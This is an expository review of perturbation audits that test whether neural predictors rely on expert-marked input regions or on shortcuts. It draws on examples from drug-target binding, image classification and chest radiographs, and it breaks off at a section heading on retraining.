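# Perturbation audits of neural predictors: testing whether a model relies on relevant input regions or on shortcuts

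## What a perturbation audit tests and why accuracy cannot show it

A perturbation audit tests what a trained machine-learning model depends on when it makes a prediction. The auditor uses inputs where experts can point to the evidence, such as the part of a protein where a drug binds or the patch of a chest X-ray that shows disease. The auditor disturbs that region, runs the model again and records how much the output changes, then does the same with a region of equal size elsewhere in the same input. If the model depends on the evidence, disturbing it should change the output more than disturbing the other region. If the output does not change more, the model's good results may well come from something else in the data.

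Two 2026 papers set out the procedure most explicitly, both for models that predict whether a drug will bind to a protein. *ISAAC* (Tarantino, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduced the comparison mainly to a single score per model. *I-SAFE* (Tarantino, Auricchio and Giudici, 2026) extended it to the whole distribution of a model's outputs.

An audit provides information only about the model. If covering a binding pocket changes a model's score, the model depends on the pocket. Determining whether the pocket makes the drug bind requires chemistry, and the auditor needs at least a provisional answer before starting. I-SAFE states explicitly that the audit does not establish causal validity.

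### Predictors, held-out accuracy and shortcuts

A predictor here is a trained model with fixed weights, a function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a score or an answer $f(x)$. Developers usually judge it on held-out data, examples they set aside at random before training. Accuracy is the share of those examples the predictor gets right. For predictors that output scores, researchers often report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A good result on held-out data is evidence that the predictor will do well on more data of the same kind, but it does not show how the predictor gets its answers.

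One way is through a shortcut, an input feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not part of the mechanism the task is about. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions varied, because it had learned location. Classifying by shape would also have worked on the original layout, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules pass a test on images with the same layout, and more data of the same kind cannot separate them.

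The same thing happens in practice. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that recognised which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the image, and predicted pneumonia reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate. In drug-target prediction, *How Advanced Artificial Intelligence Technologies Shape Drug–Drug and Drug–Target Interaction Modeling* (Sun and Wang, 2026) describes models that memorise the drugs and proteins that appear often in training. These models give a pair a high score if its drug or protein had many positive labels, whether or not the two are chemically compatible.

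*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that researchers have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proposes one that splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, and in deployment it carries none. This definition is precise, but it excludes the stars and moons example, where shape alone determines the label and location adds no information.

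D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish two problems. Some skin-lesion images carry ink marks that doctors drew around suspicious spots, perhaps using information that is not in the image, so the most accurate predictor on such data has to use the ink. In other tasks, the relevant features are enough to achieve the best accuracy, but many different predictors achieve it, and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. D'Amour and colleagues found that models from the same training procedure, differing only in the random seed, could perform equally well on held-out data and still behave differently on tests designed to probe them. A perturbation audit applies to both problems because it measures the finished predictor's reliance on a given part of the input, meaning how much the output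 depends on that part.

A model that relies on a shortcut can have higher held-out accuracy than one that does not. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that validation and test data often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, put a translucent watermark on 80% of their dog pictures and 20% of their cat pictures and trained classifiers on the result. On test pictures with the same pattern, these classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.92, while classifiers trained without the misleading pattern reached 0.89 and 0.90 on their own test data. When the watermark appeared equally often on cats and dogs, the AUROC of the classifiers trained with the pattern dropped to 0.79.

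### Observing a model and intervening on its input

Accuracy is an observational measure, because the developer runs the predictor on data as collected and counts the correct predictions. If two features always occur together in the data, observation cannot show which of them the predictor uses. To separate them, the auditor intervenes by changing one part of an input and leaving the rest alone, then runs the same predictor again. The response is the difference $f(x') - f(x)$ between the output for the changed input $x'$ and the output for the original input $x$.

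Suppose every horse photograph in a collection has a photographer's tag in the lower left corner, and no other photograph does. Model A has learned what horses look like, and model B has learned the tag. Both label every test photograph correctly. The auditor covers equal-sized patches one at a time and records each model's score for "horse" (the figures are invented).

| Patch covered | Model A | Model B |
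|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| On the horse | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| On the tag | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| On the grass | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The second and third rows distinguish the two models. The last row also matters, because an auditor who has not noticed the tag will probably compare the horse with an arbitrary patch, such as the grass. Model A responds strongly to perturbing the horse and hardly at all to perturbing the grass. Model B responds to neither, so the auditor learns that it does not depend on the horse but still has to find out what it does depend on.

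Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a real pair like this in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. (Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.) They compared a deep neural network with an older type of image classifier, based on a technique called Fisher vectors. Both had excellent test accuracy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images. About a fifth of the horse pictures contained a source tag, which had gone unnoticed for years. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the Fisher-vector model's "horse" decision but left the deep network's virtually unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". The deep network used a different shortcut for aeroplanes, which it recognised partly by the artificial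 padding at the edges of the image, usually plain blue sky.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) repeats the demonstration with a planted cue, a white square in the corner of the automobile pictures. The model trained on those pictures scores 98% on test images with the square and 63% on images without it, while a model trained without the square has nearly the same accuracy on both sets.

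### The four ingredients

In the horse example, the auditor knew which part of the input to check. A general procedure needs four things, which I-SAFE defines formally for any input that divides into $M$ identifiable components, such as the residues of a protein or the patches of an image.

The structural prior is a source, independent of the model, that marks which components should carry the evidence. For each input $x$ it gives a set $P(x)$, the prior region, which must contain at least one component but not all of them. The operator $\Phi(x, S)$ disturbs a chosen set $S$ of components, for instance by masking them, and leaves the others unchanged. The matched control is a second set $S'$ of the same size that lies entirely outside the prior region. The auditor applies the same operator to both sets. The score summarizes the two responses in one or a few numbers that can be compared across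 models.

Together they show whether the output changes more when the auditor disturbs the prior region than an equal region elsewhere. Without the control, a large response would be hard to interpret. A predictor may react to any grey patch or missing stretch of sequence because its training data contained nothing like it.

*Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence* (2026) gives an example from a task of answering questions about images. Accuracy on 170 matched pairs was 0.641 with the images intact. Masking the part needed to answer the question lowered it to 0.359, while masking an equal area elsewhere lowered it only to 0.635, so covering pixels did almost no harm in itself. The difference between the two drops (0.282 and 0.006) is 0.276, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.200 to 0.347. *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026)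 applies the same comparison to medical models that take both images and text, with a random mask of the same area as the control.

Results are seldom this clean. The three drug-target models in ISAAC had AUROCs within about three points of one another, but their audit scores differed clearly.

ISAAC and I-SAFE call a disturbance inside the prior region "mechanistic" and its control "spurious". These terms overstate what the test shows. Tarantino and colleagues caution in I-SAFE that "spurious" means only "outside the chosen prior", and that such components may matter scientifically. A strong response outside the prior region therefore does not prove that the model uses a shortcut, because the prior may be incomplete. Clark and colleagues give a second, subtler reason. If a watermark unrelated to the label overlaps the animal in a picture, a good classifier may rightly depend on the watermark,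 although it is uninformative, to subtract it from the animal.

### How the audit differs from neighbouring methods

Heat maps, the most familiar tool for looking into a predictor, display the importance score that an attribution method assigns to each pixel or other input feature. Users commonly assume that the bright areas are what the model has learned to use. Clark and colleagues tested that assumption with their watermarked cats and dogs. They trained one group of classifiers on data where the watermark went with dogs, a second where it was equally common in both classes, and a third with no watermarks. They then applied five attribution methods to each group and found that the maps mostly highlighted whatever stood out in the picture. Whether the test picture contained a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the importance that the methods gave to that area, compared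 with 2% to 3% for whether the watermark had been informative or merely present in training.

This matters for the horse example because Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag with a heat map, and Clark and colleagues used the same method with the same settings. The map helped show where to look, but the evidence against the Fisher-vector model comes from what happened when the researchers cut the tag out and pasted it in.

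A perturbation audit also provides a standard to compare the model with, which a faithful heat map would lack. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions: whether disturbing a region changes the prediction, and whether the explanation agrees with established medical knowledge. A model can pass on one and fail on the other. The audit combines them by using domain knowledge to choose a region and then disturbing that region to see whether the prediction changes.

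Other researchers try to keep shortcuts out of models during training. Group distributionally robust optimisation trains for the worst-performing subgroup instead of the average. Invariant risk minimisation favours features whose relation to the label holds across several environments. Right for the Right Reasons penalises a model for giving weight to regions that experts have marked as irrelevant. These methods all change the model, whereas an audit examines an existing model and so can also check whether the training worked. This check is useful because, as Delzer and Bender found, many correction methods need labels identifying the examples that contain the misleading feature, which are rarely available, and validation sets often hold too few counterexamples to choose reliably between the corrected models.

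Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how a network turns inputs into answers by altering its activations, the intermediate values it computes between input and output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) argues that this is sometimes necessary, because two models with identical input-output behaviour may carry out very different computations. A perturbation audit cannot distinguish such models. It can show that a drug-target model depends on the binding pocket, but not what the model computes from it. However, the audit requires only the ability to run the model, and Barez and colleagues concede that outsiders often have no access to activations.

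### From occlusion tests to explicit protocols

The idea goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which tested whether an image classifier was locating the object or just using its surroundings. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across each picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made that probability fall sharply, and the top answer became "tennis ball". A year later, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Zhou and colleagues replaced the grey square with a patch of random pixels.

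Zeiler and Fergus also tested whether the network matched up corresponding parts of different faces. In five pictures of dogs, they covered the same eye, or the nose, and measured how consistently the network's internal features changed from dog to dog. As a control, they covered random parts. At the fifth layer, the changes were more consistent for eyes and noses than for random parts, but at the seventh layer the gap had mostly closed. This experiment did not test for shortcuts, but the later audit design is built on the same comparison between a named region and a random one.

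In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues listed "contrastive evaluations", which compare a model's outputs on an input and on modified versions of it, as one of three established kinds of stress test. The 2026 protocols mostly add stricter procedures. In ISAAC, Tarantino and colleagues freeze the model before the audit, take the prior from a source independent of the model, match every perturbation with a control of the same size, and apply identical perturbations to every model under comparison. I-SAFE keeps this design and acknowledges that an audit's strength depends on the scientific quality of its prior.

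## Choosing the region where the evidence should lie

An auditor has to decide where the evidence should lie before disturbing anything. In I-SAFE, Tarantino and colleagues define a structural prior as a map

$$\mathcal{P}: \mathcal{X} \to 2^{[M]}, \qquad \emptyset \subsetneq \mathcal{P}(x) \subsetneq [M] \ \text{ for every } x,$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible inputs, $[M]$ is the list of an input's components, and $2^{[M]}$ is the collection of all subsets of that list.

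The prior maps each input to its own region because the location of the evidence varies between inputs. A binding pocket occupies different positions in different proteins, and a tumour can appear anywhere in a lung. The region cannot be empty, because the auditor would have nothing to disturb, and it can cover at most half of the input, because a control of equal size has to fit outside it.

The prior also has to come from domain knowledge, not from the predictor, or the test would be circular. If the auditor used the heat map of the invented horse classifier to choose the region, the region would be the photographer's tag that the model had learned to rely on. Covering the tag would strongly change the model's output, so the model would pass.

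### How priors are made and how they err

| Source of the prior | How it is made | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Binding pockets | Researchers collect the residues that touch drugs in solved protein structures | Omits sites where few known drugs bind |
| Object masks | Annotators outline the object that the label names | Omits informative surroundings and includes anything in front of the object |
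| "Core" and "spurious" regions | Annotators judge image features that a neural network has picked out | Varies with the wording of the question and with the network |
| Radiologists' boxes | Radiologists draw rectangles around signs of disease | Includes some healthy tissue |
| Anatomical segmentations | A separate model outlines the organs | Too broad to separate diseased from healthy tissue |
| Sequence motifs | A program searches for short patterns with a known function | Matches some patterns by chance and omits evidence outside them |

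ISAAC and I-SAFE both take their prior from KLIFS, a database of protein kinases and the small molecules that bind them. Kinases are enzymes that carry signals inside cells, and many cancer drugs work by blocking them. The database began with the 1,734 structures of human kinase domains available in August 2012, as Kooistra, Kanev and colleagues (2015) explain in *KLIFS*. Its founders listed the residues that touched any inhibitor bound in the enzyme's main cleft, where ATP, the cell's fuel molecule, normally sits. This gave 85 positions, and an alignment of kinase sequences and structures identifies the same positions in other kinases.

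The list pools contacts from many drugs and many kinases, so it is broader than the set of residues that any one drug touches. It may also be incomplete. *Analyzing Kinase Similarity in Small Molecule and Protein Structural Space* describes the 85 residues as covering "most" interactions with known inhibitors, and Tarantino and colleagues acknowledge in ISAAC that they may not include every residue that affects binding strength. Kanev, de Graaf and colleagues (2020), in a second paper titled *KLIFS*, report that by August 2020 the database held structures with more than 3,300 different inhibitors. These were only about 2% of the kinase inhibitors in ChEMBL, a large public database of drug-like molecules, but nearly 60% of the inhibitors there resembled at least one of them. The pocket is a less certain guide to which residues the other 40% or so touch.

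For proteins, a motif is an easier prior to obtain because it requires only the sequence. Most kinases contain the motif DFG, three consecutive amino acids that form part of the KLIFS pocket. However, a short pattern can also match in the wrong place. If all 20 amino acids were equally common, a given run of three would appear by chance in about one in ten proteins of 800 residues. A motif that nearly all kinases share also cannot explain why a drug binds one kinase and not another.

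In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) labelled regions of photographs without outlining each one by hand. They used a network trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input, whose internal features tend to match things people can recognise. For each of 232 object classes, they picked the five features that contributed most to the network's prediction. Five crowd workers looked at example images and heat maps for each feature and decided whether it showed the main object, a separate object or the background. The majority labelled 1,000 features core, meaning part of the main object, and 160 spurious. The network's activation maps for each feature then served as masks on 65 images.

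For the larger version of the dataset, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, 2022) asked workers whether each feature's masks highlighted the same thing across many images. The workers confirmed this for 96.5% of core features but only 86.8% of spurious ones. This check doesn't test whether a mask covers the whole feature, and Singla and Feizi note that a mask may cover only part of what it marks. The masks will also miss any cue that the audited model uses but the network that produced them ignores.

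The labels also depend on the question workers are asked. When Singla and Feizi first defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label, workers called a dog's limbs spurious, since a dog is still recognisable without visible limbs. Singla and Feizi then changed the definition to "not part of the object". Even with a fixed definition, the right region varies with the class. Singla and colleagues found that one feature, probably mountains, was spurious for ibex and core for volcanoes. Some spurious features are also evidence for the class. For example, a flame is not part of a matchstick, but it is good evidence that one is present, especially when its glare hides the stick.

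Medical images let researchers compare narrow and broad priors. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used a separate model to outline the lungs and heart, then drew a slightly enlarged envelope around them. On average, this region contained 99.0% of the pixels that radiologists had marked in images from Stanford Hospital, 98.0% in images from two hospitals in Hanoi, and 96.3% in images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH figure is lower because some of the radiologists' boxes extend over the chest wall.

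So the chest region misses very little, but passing an audit based on it would not mean much, because a model could respond strongly to the chest while ignoring the disease. In the same study, one classifier's heat maps were concentrated on the chest about as much when it wrongly reported a disease as when it was right. Radiologists' marks are far more specific, though even experts disagree about them. When radiologists marked the most representative point of each of 520 findings in the Stanford images, the point fell inside the reference outline 88.8% of the time.

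### What a usable prior costs

More specific priors tend to cover fewer inputs. The chest outline was usable for 98.8% of the 21,834 NIH test images, but only 171, under 1%, had a radiologist's box. Boxes also mark only disease that is present, so they provide no prior region for a healthy patient.

In the drug-target audits, the requirement removed nearly half of the proteins. The data come from Davis, a benchmark that tests 442 kinases against 72 inhibitors. In ISAAC, Tarantino and colleagues report the losses at each step:

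| Requirement | Kinases left | Share of test kinases |
|---|---|---|
| In the test data | 379 | 100% |
| KLIFS lists a pocket | 321 | 84.7% |
| Every pocket residue has an unambiguous position in the sequence | 208 | 54.9% |

Problems matching positions excluded more kinases (113) than missing annotations did (58). *Dark kinase annotation, mining, and visualization using the Protein Kinase Ontology* describes the same difficulty. KLIFS numbers positions as in the structure files, so researchers have to convert them to full-sequence numbering, and some entries cannot be converted. Structures may also lack part of the pocket.

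This selection does not favour any of the three audited models, because the filter ignores their outputs and all three are tested on the same 208 kinases. But it limits how far the conclusion generalises, since kinases with complete, well-annotated structures are probably the ones chemists have studied most, and a model might perform differently on the other 171. Reporting accuracy separately for the excluded kinases would be a simple first check. An auditor could also try to recover some of them using the KLIFS sequence alignment, which covers all human kinases, and test whether these less certain pockets give the same result.

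The final audit set has 3,044 drug-target pairs, of which only 154 (5.1%) are binding pairs. This complicates the choice of region. If a drug does not bind a kinase, damaging the pocket leaves the correct answer unchanged, so even a model that had learned binding perfectly might barely change its prediction. Results for the 154 binding pairs alone would be easier to interpret, though less precise.

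Filtering can also remove the cases an audit is meant to catch. In the larger Salient ImageNet dataset, workers labelled all five features spurious for 15 of the 1,000 classes. An auditor who used the core masks as the prior would have an empty region for these classes and would have to drop them, even though the model is most likely to rely on a shortcut there.

### When the prior misses real evidence

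Some drugs bind outside the main pocket. *Structural features of the protein kinase domain and targeted binding* describes the PIF pocket, a site on the kinase PDK1 that lies well away from the ATP site and is a target for new inhibitors. If an audit included such an inhibitor, its binding site would count as part of the control region. A model that had learned the chemistry correctly would respond weakly to changes in the KLIFS pocket and strongly to some of the controls, so it would wrongly get a bad score.

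Residues can also affect binding without touching the drug. *Towards Precision Protein-Ligand Affinity Prediction Benchmark* (2025) notes that the leukaemia drug imatinib binds more strongly to the inactive shape of the kinase ABL1 than to the active one. Parts of the protein outside the pocket help determine which shape it takes.

Known cases of kinase ligands binding outside the ATP site are rare. *Integrated Framework for Probing Multimodal Protein Foundation Models with Structure-Functional Interpretability Analysis* describes a collection of 4,219 kinase-ligand structures. Only 9 contain inhibitors classed as binding far from the ATP site, and another 103 contain other allosteric ligands (molecules that act from outside the active site), which together make up less than 3% of the collection. The true share could be higher, because researchers mostly solve structures for the kinds of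 drug they already develop. *Explainable AI reveals the allosteric blind spot in protein-ligand binding predictions* combines two sources to get 353 allosteric kinase complexes, although its definition of allosteric includes sites right beside the ATP pocket.

The damage from an incomplete prior also depends on the size of the region. For example, a protein might have 600 residues, 85 of them in the pocket. Disturbing the whole pocket affects all the evidence inside it. A control of 85 residues drawn at random from the other 515 includes each of them with probability 85/515, or about one in six. If the effects of disturbing individual residues add up, the evidence outside the pocket would need about six times the total weight of the evidence inside before the average control response matched the pocket response. A few overlooked residues would lower a good model's score, but the model would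 still appear to rely on the pocket.

This protection weakens as the region grows. If an object fills a third of a picture, the missed evidence needs only twice the weight. The protection disappears for a drug that binds entirely outside the pocket, because the pocket then carries no weight. The calculation also does not hold if the effects are not additive, as is common in neural networks.

An auditor can distinguish an incomplete prior from a shortcut by dividing the rest of the protein into blocks and disturbing them one at a time. A strong response at the PIF pocket of PDK1 would suggest that the prior is incomplete, while one in a stretch with no known role in binding would make a shortcut more likely. Adding a block to the prior merely because the model responded to it would bring back the circularity that the definition excludes. The auditor should add a block only if structures or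 experiments support including it, and should run the revised audit on new inputs.

A more direct test uses two drugs that bind the kinase PDK1, one in the ATP pocket and the other at a distant site. If a model relies on where each drug binds, perturbing the ATP pocket should change its prediction more for the first drug, and perturbing the distant site should change it more for the second. The effects may not separate perfectly, because the two sites influence each other.

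### When the shortcut lies inside the prior region

A prior region can also contain a shortcut, so a model that relies on the shortcut can pass the audit. In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, the heat map for a network feature covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, but further analysis showed that the feature was responding to the wires. An auditor who blurred the whole animal would also blur the wires, and could wrongly conclude that a model using this feature relies on the cougar.

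In drug-target prediction, a model can use the pocket simply to identify the kinase. That is enough for the shortcut Sun and Wang describe, in which the model memorises how often each kinase bound something in training. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TAPB*, call this problem target prior bias ("prior" here means the model's expectation about a protein, not the structural prior) and propose a training method to reduce it. The 85 pocket residues carry plenty of identifying information, and Kanev and colleagues mention two research groups that used the KLIFS pocket alignment to describe each kinase in their own prediction models. If a model identifies kinases by their pockets, masking the pocket will change its output a great deal, even if it has learned nothing about how drugs fit.

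The way the Davis data were split makes this a practical concern. ISAAC randomly assigns a fifth of the data to the test set, yet 379 of the 442 kinases appear there, so the split must have divided drug-kinase pairs rather than kinases. Most of the audited kinases therefore probably also appeared in training, paired with other drugs, and the models could have memorised them.

One way to look for a name tag is to repeat the same pocket perturbation with different drugs. Suppose the model's raw score is just a drug term plus a protein term, $f(d,t) = a(d) + b(t)$, so that it ignores how the two fit together. If $t'$ is the protein with its pocket disturbed, the response is

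$$f(d,t') - f(d,t) = b(t') - b(t),$$

which is the same for every drug $d$. A model that uses the fit between drug and pocket should instead show responses that vary with the drug. Variation is not conclusive, however. A model could have memorised which named drugs bind which named kinases, and its responses would vary as well.

Real mutations provide a stronger test. *Towards Precision Protein-Ligand Affinity Prediction Benchmark* reports that T790M, a single change in the cancer-related kinase EGFR, makes the drug lapatinib bind about 360 times more weakly. Because the mutant is still almost identical to normal EGFR, a model that only recognises the protein should barely change its prediction, whereas a model that tracks binding should lower it sharply for lapatinib and by different amounts for other drugs. The paper also adds 4,032 pairs to Davis, covering 56 mutated or chemically modified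 kinase sequences and all 72 drugs. An auditor can compare the model's responses with these measured changes in binding, provided that the model did not train on those variants.

Coarser changes do not separate the two explanations. Transplanting a whole pocket into another kinase moves both the binding site and the features that identify the original kinase. Shuffling the proteins in a dataset has a similar weakness. *Chemical and geometric representation fidelity improves drug–target affinity prediction* (2026) reports that the affinity model ReGeoDTA did worse on three benchmarks when its developers shuffled the proteins or replaced their sequences with random ones. This is evidence that the model needs the protein input, but a model that had memorised each protein's binding record would also do worse if it could not identify the proteins correctly.

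Researchers could learn more from a variation on this test in which they give each protein its own random sequence, keep it the same throughout training and testing, and train a new model. The sequences would still work as names but would contain no chemistry, so any accuracy above that of a model given only the drugs would show how much names alone can contribute on this dataset. It would not show how much an existing predictor relies on them. The closest equivalent for an existing predictor is to repeat the audit on kinases that were absent from its training data, where a memorised name is of no use.

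## Choosing how to disturb a region

Once the auditor has chosen a prior region, the operator determines what happens to the evidence inside it. Ideally, the operator would only delete that evidence, but most models cannot take an input with missing parts. An image classifier usually needs a value for every pixel, and a protein model needs a letter at every position. The auditor therefore has to fill the gap with something, and the model will process that filler like any other input.

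### The main operators

| Operator | What it removes | What it leaves | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking (black or grey pixels, a mask token) | All content of the region | Position, size and outline of the region | A flat patch with hard edges, or a run of a rare symbol |
| Additive noise | Fine detail first, large shapes only at high strength | Average brightness and rough layout | Grain |
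| Blur | Edges and texture | Average colour and rough layout | Unusual smoothness |
| Substitution by a similar element | The exact identity of each element | Its general type | A different, specific element |
| Resampling from data | This input's own values | Values typical of the dataset | Real content from another input, which may contradict the rest |
| Inpainting by a generative model | Details that the surroundings do not predict | Whatever the surroundings do predict | Plausible invented content |
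| Graded edit by an image-editing model | One chosen property, a step at a time | Ideally, everything else | Side effects of the editing model |

The drug-target audits use masking and substitution. In ISAAC, Tarantino and colleagues mask a residue by replacing it with the letter X, which erases the residue's identity but preserves the sequence length. For substitution, they draw a random amino acid from the same physicochemical class, for example replacing one positively charged residue with another. The result looks more like an ordinary protein than a row of X's does. However, same-class substitution cannot test whether the model depends on the class itself. Under most classifications, it would never produce the EGFR mutation T790M, which replaces a polar residue with a water-repelling one.

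An operator that suits one kind of data may not suit another. Blur works on photographs because neighbouring pixels are related, but neighbouring columns in a table of bank customers may be unrelated, such as age and postcode. Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022) warn in *BASED-XAI* that blurring such tables can produce extremely unrealistic inputs. They instead compared three replacements: the column's median, a random value from the same column, and the value furthest from the original. For categories such as occupation, they always used an existing category as the replacement. Even then, drawing each column's value separately can combine values that never occur together, such as an age of 12 and a mortgage.

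Inpainting avoids most visible flaws, but it can restore the evidence the auditor meant to remove. If an auditor removes a horse's body and leaves its legs, a good inpainting model will probably draw the body back in. The output would then change little, and the auditor might conclude that the classifier does not rely on the horse. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) add in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* that a picture can look convincing to people and still differ from the training data in ways that affect a classifier.

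### Graded edits

Image-editing models let an auditor change a property, such as the colour of an animal's fur, without covering anything. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, use editing models that build a picture by repeatedly estimating and removing noise. At each step $t$, the model makes one noise estimate without the text instruction, $e(z_t, \varnothing)$, and one with it, $e(z_t, c)$, where $z_t$ is the unfinished picture. It then combines them:

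$$\bar e = e(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\bigl(e(z_t, c) - e(z_t, \varnothing)\bigr).$$

The guidance scale $s$ sets the strength of the edit. Raising it step by step gives a series of pictures with increasingly dark fur.

Penzel and Denzler tested this on three classifiers of cats and dogs, one trained on ordinary pictures, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. The two biased classifiers scored about 93% on pictures with the colour pattern they were trained on and under 50% on pictures with the reverse pattern. For each classifier, they measured the average size of the change in output per editing step. In their main example, which darkened the fur, this average was 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased classifiers and 0.0099 for the unbiased one, so it hardly separated them. However, the edit flipped the answer of both biased classifiers but not of the unbiased one.

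Darkening the background instead gave at most 0.0006. This is a useful control but not a matched one, because the same guidance scale may not change fur and background by the same amount. Penzel and Denzler also shuffled the order of the outputs 10,000 times to check whether each change was systematic. All six results passed, including one of only 0.00006, so passing this test is little evidence that an effect is large enough to matter.

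### When the output changes because the input is strange

Every method of disturbing a region can create out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike anything in the training data. Training does little to constrain how a model responds to these inputs, and it often responds with high confidence. Qiu and colleagues cite a handwritten-digit classifier that classified an image of pure random noise with 91% confidence. If masking a region changes the output, the mask may have removed evidence the model needed, or the model may be responding to the unfamiliar mask itself.

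In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much these two effects can differ. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and it classified 76.68% of intact test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to name the object, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

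Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the model was using. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the model into a state that never arose in training. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component with the constant $a^*$ that does the least damage on average:

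$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(f_a(x),\, f(x)\bigr),$$

where $f_a(x)$ is the model's output with the component fixed at $a$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that output is from the original. Any constant removes everything the component carried about the particular input, so damage beyond this minimum must come from spoofing.

They applied this to the internal components of GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. For the median component, the best constant caused 11% of the damage caused by replacement with zero, 33% of that caused by the average value, and 18% of that caused by a value from another input. So on this task, most of the effect that the common methods measured was spoofing. The shares may differ for input regions, but the result is a reason to doubt that zero,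 the average or a random sample is a neutral filler.

### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in image classifiers and named it missingness bias in their paper *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a set. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network and needs a complete grid, so they blacked out patches for it, whereas they could leave the patches out for the transformer.

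When a random half of each image's patches was blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which look somewhat like a grid of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and once a quarter of the image was black, they were mostly unrelated to the picture. The transformer's prediction often stayed the same, and when it changed, the new class was usually related to the original. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out reduced the problem considerably.

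Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on intact and on disturbed inputs. If $p_c$ is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $p'_c$ is the share of disturbed inputs, then

$$\text{MissingnessBias}(f) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_c p'_c \log \frac{p'_c}{p_c}.$$

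This is zero when the shares are the same and grows as they diverge. The disturbed inputs are missing randomly chosen parts, so in principle no class should gain.

This measure misses errors that cancel out. If masking changes ten predictions from tumour to healthy and ten from healthy to tumour, the shares stay the same. The measure can also be positive when the model makes the best predictions it can from the masked input. Suppose 90% of patients are healthy and the mask hides nearly everything. The best guess for every patient is then "healthy", which raises that class's share from 90% to 100% and gives a bias of $\log(1/0.9) \approx 0.105$.

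Sridhar and colleagues also propose a correction that takes little compute and leaves the model unchanged. They pass the model's raw class scores $z$ through a linear layer, $R(z) = Wz + b$, and fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected output on a disturbed input matches the model's original output on the intact one. Ideally, each fraction of missing input gets a separate fit. On chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, this lowered the bias from 0.170 to 0.009, compared with 0.027 for retraining. Retraining worked better on brain scans.

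Their results also qualify the 2022 finding about transformers. On CheXpert, making a vision transformer ignore the missing patches lowered the bias only from 0.170 to 0.150. XGBoost, a method for tabular data, has built-in handling of missing values, but using it increased the bias on two datasets. An auditor therefore can't assume that masking is safe just because a model is designed to handle missing input.

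Calibration helps an audit less than these numbers suggest. The fitting procedure rewards recovery of the original answer, whatever caused the change. An auditor who fitted it on inputs with the prior region masked would be training it to undo the very response the audit is meant to measure, so the fitting should use randomly placed masks. And many drug-target models output a single score, for which the correction is just $R(z) = wz + b$. If $x_P$ is the input with the prior region disturbed and $x_C$ is the input with the control disturbed, then

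$$R(f(x_P)) - R(f(x_C)) = w\,\bigl(f(x_P) - f(x_C)\bigr).$$

The correction rescales the gap between the two outputs but cannot remove any part of it that comes from the mask.

### Retraining on disturbed data

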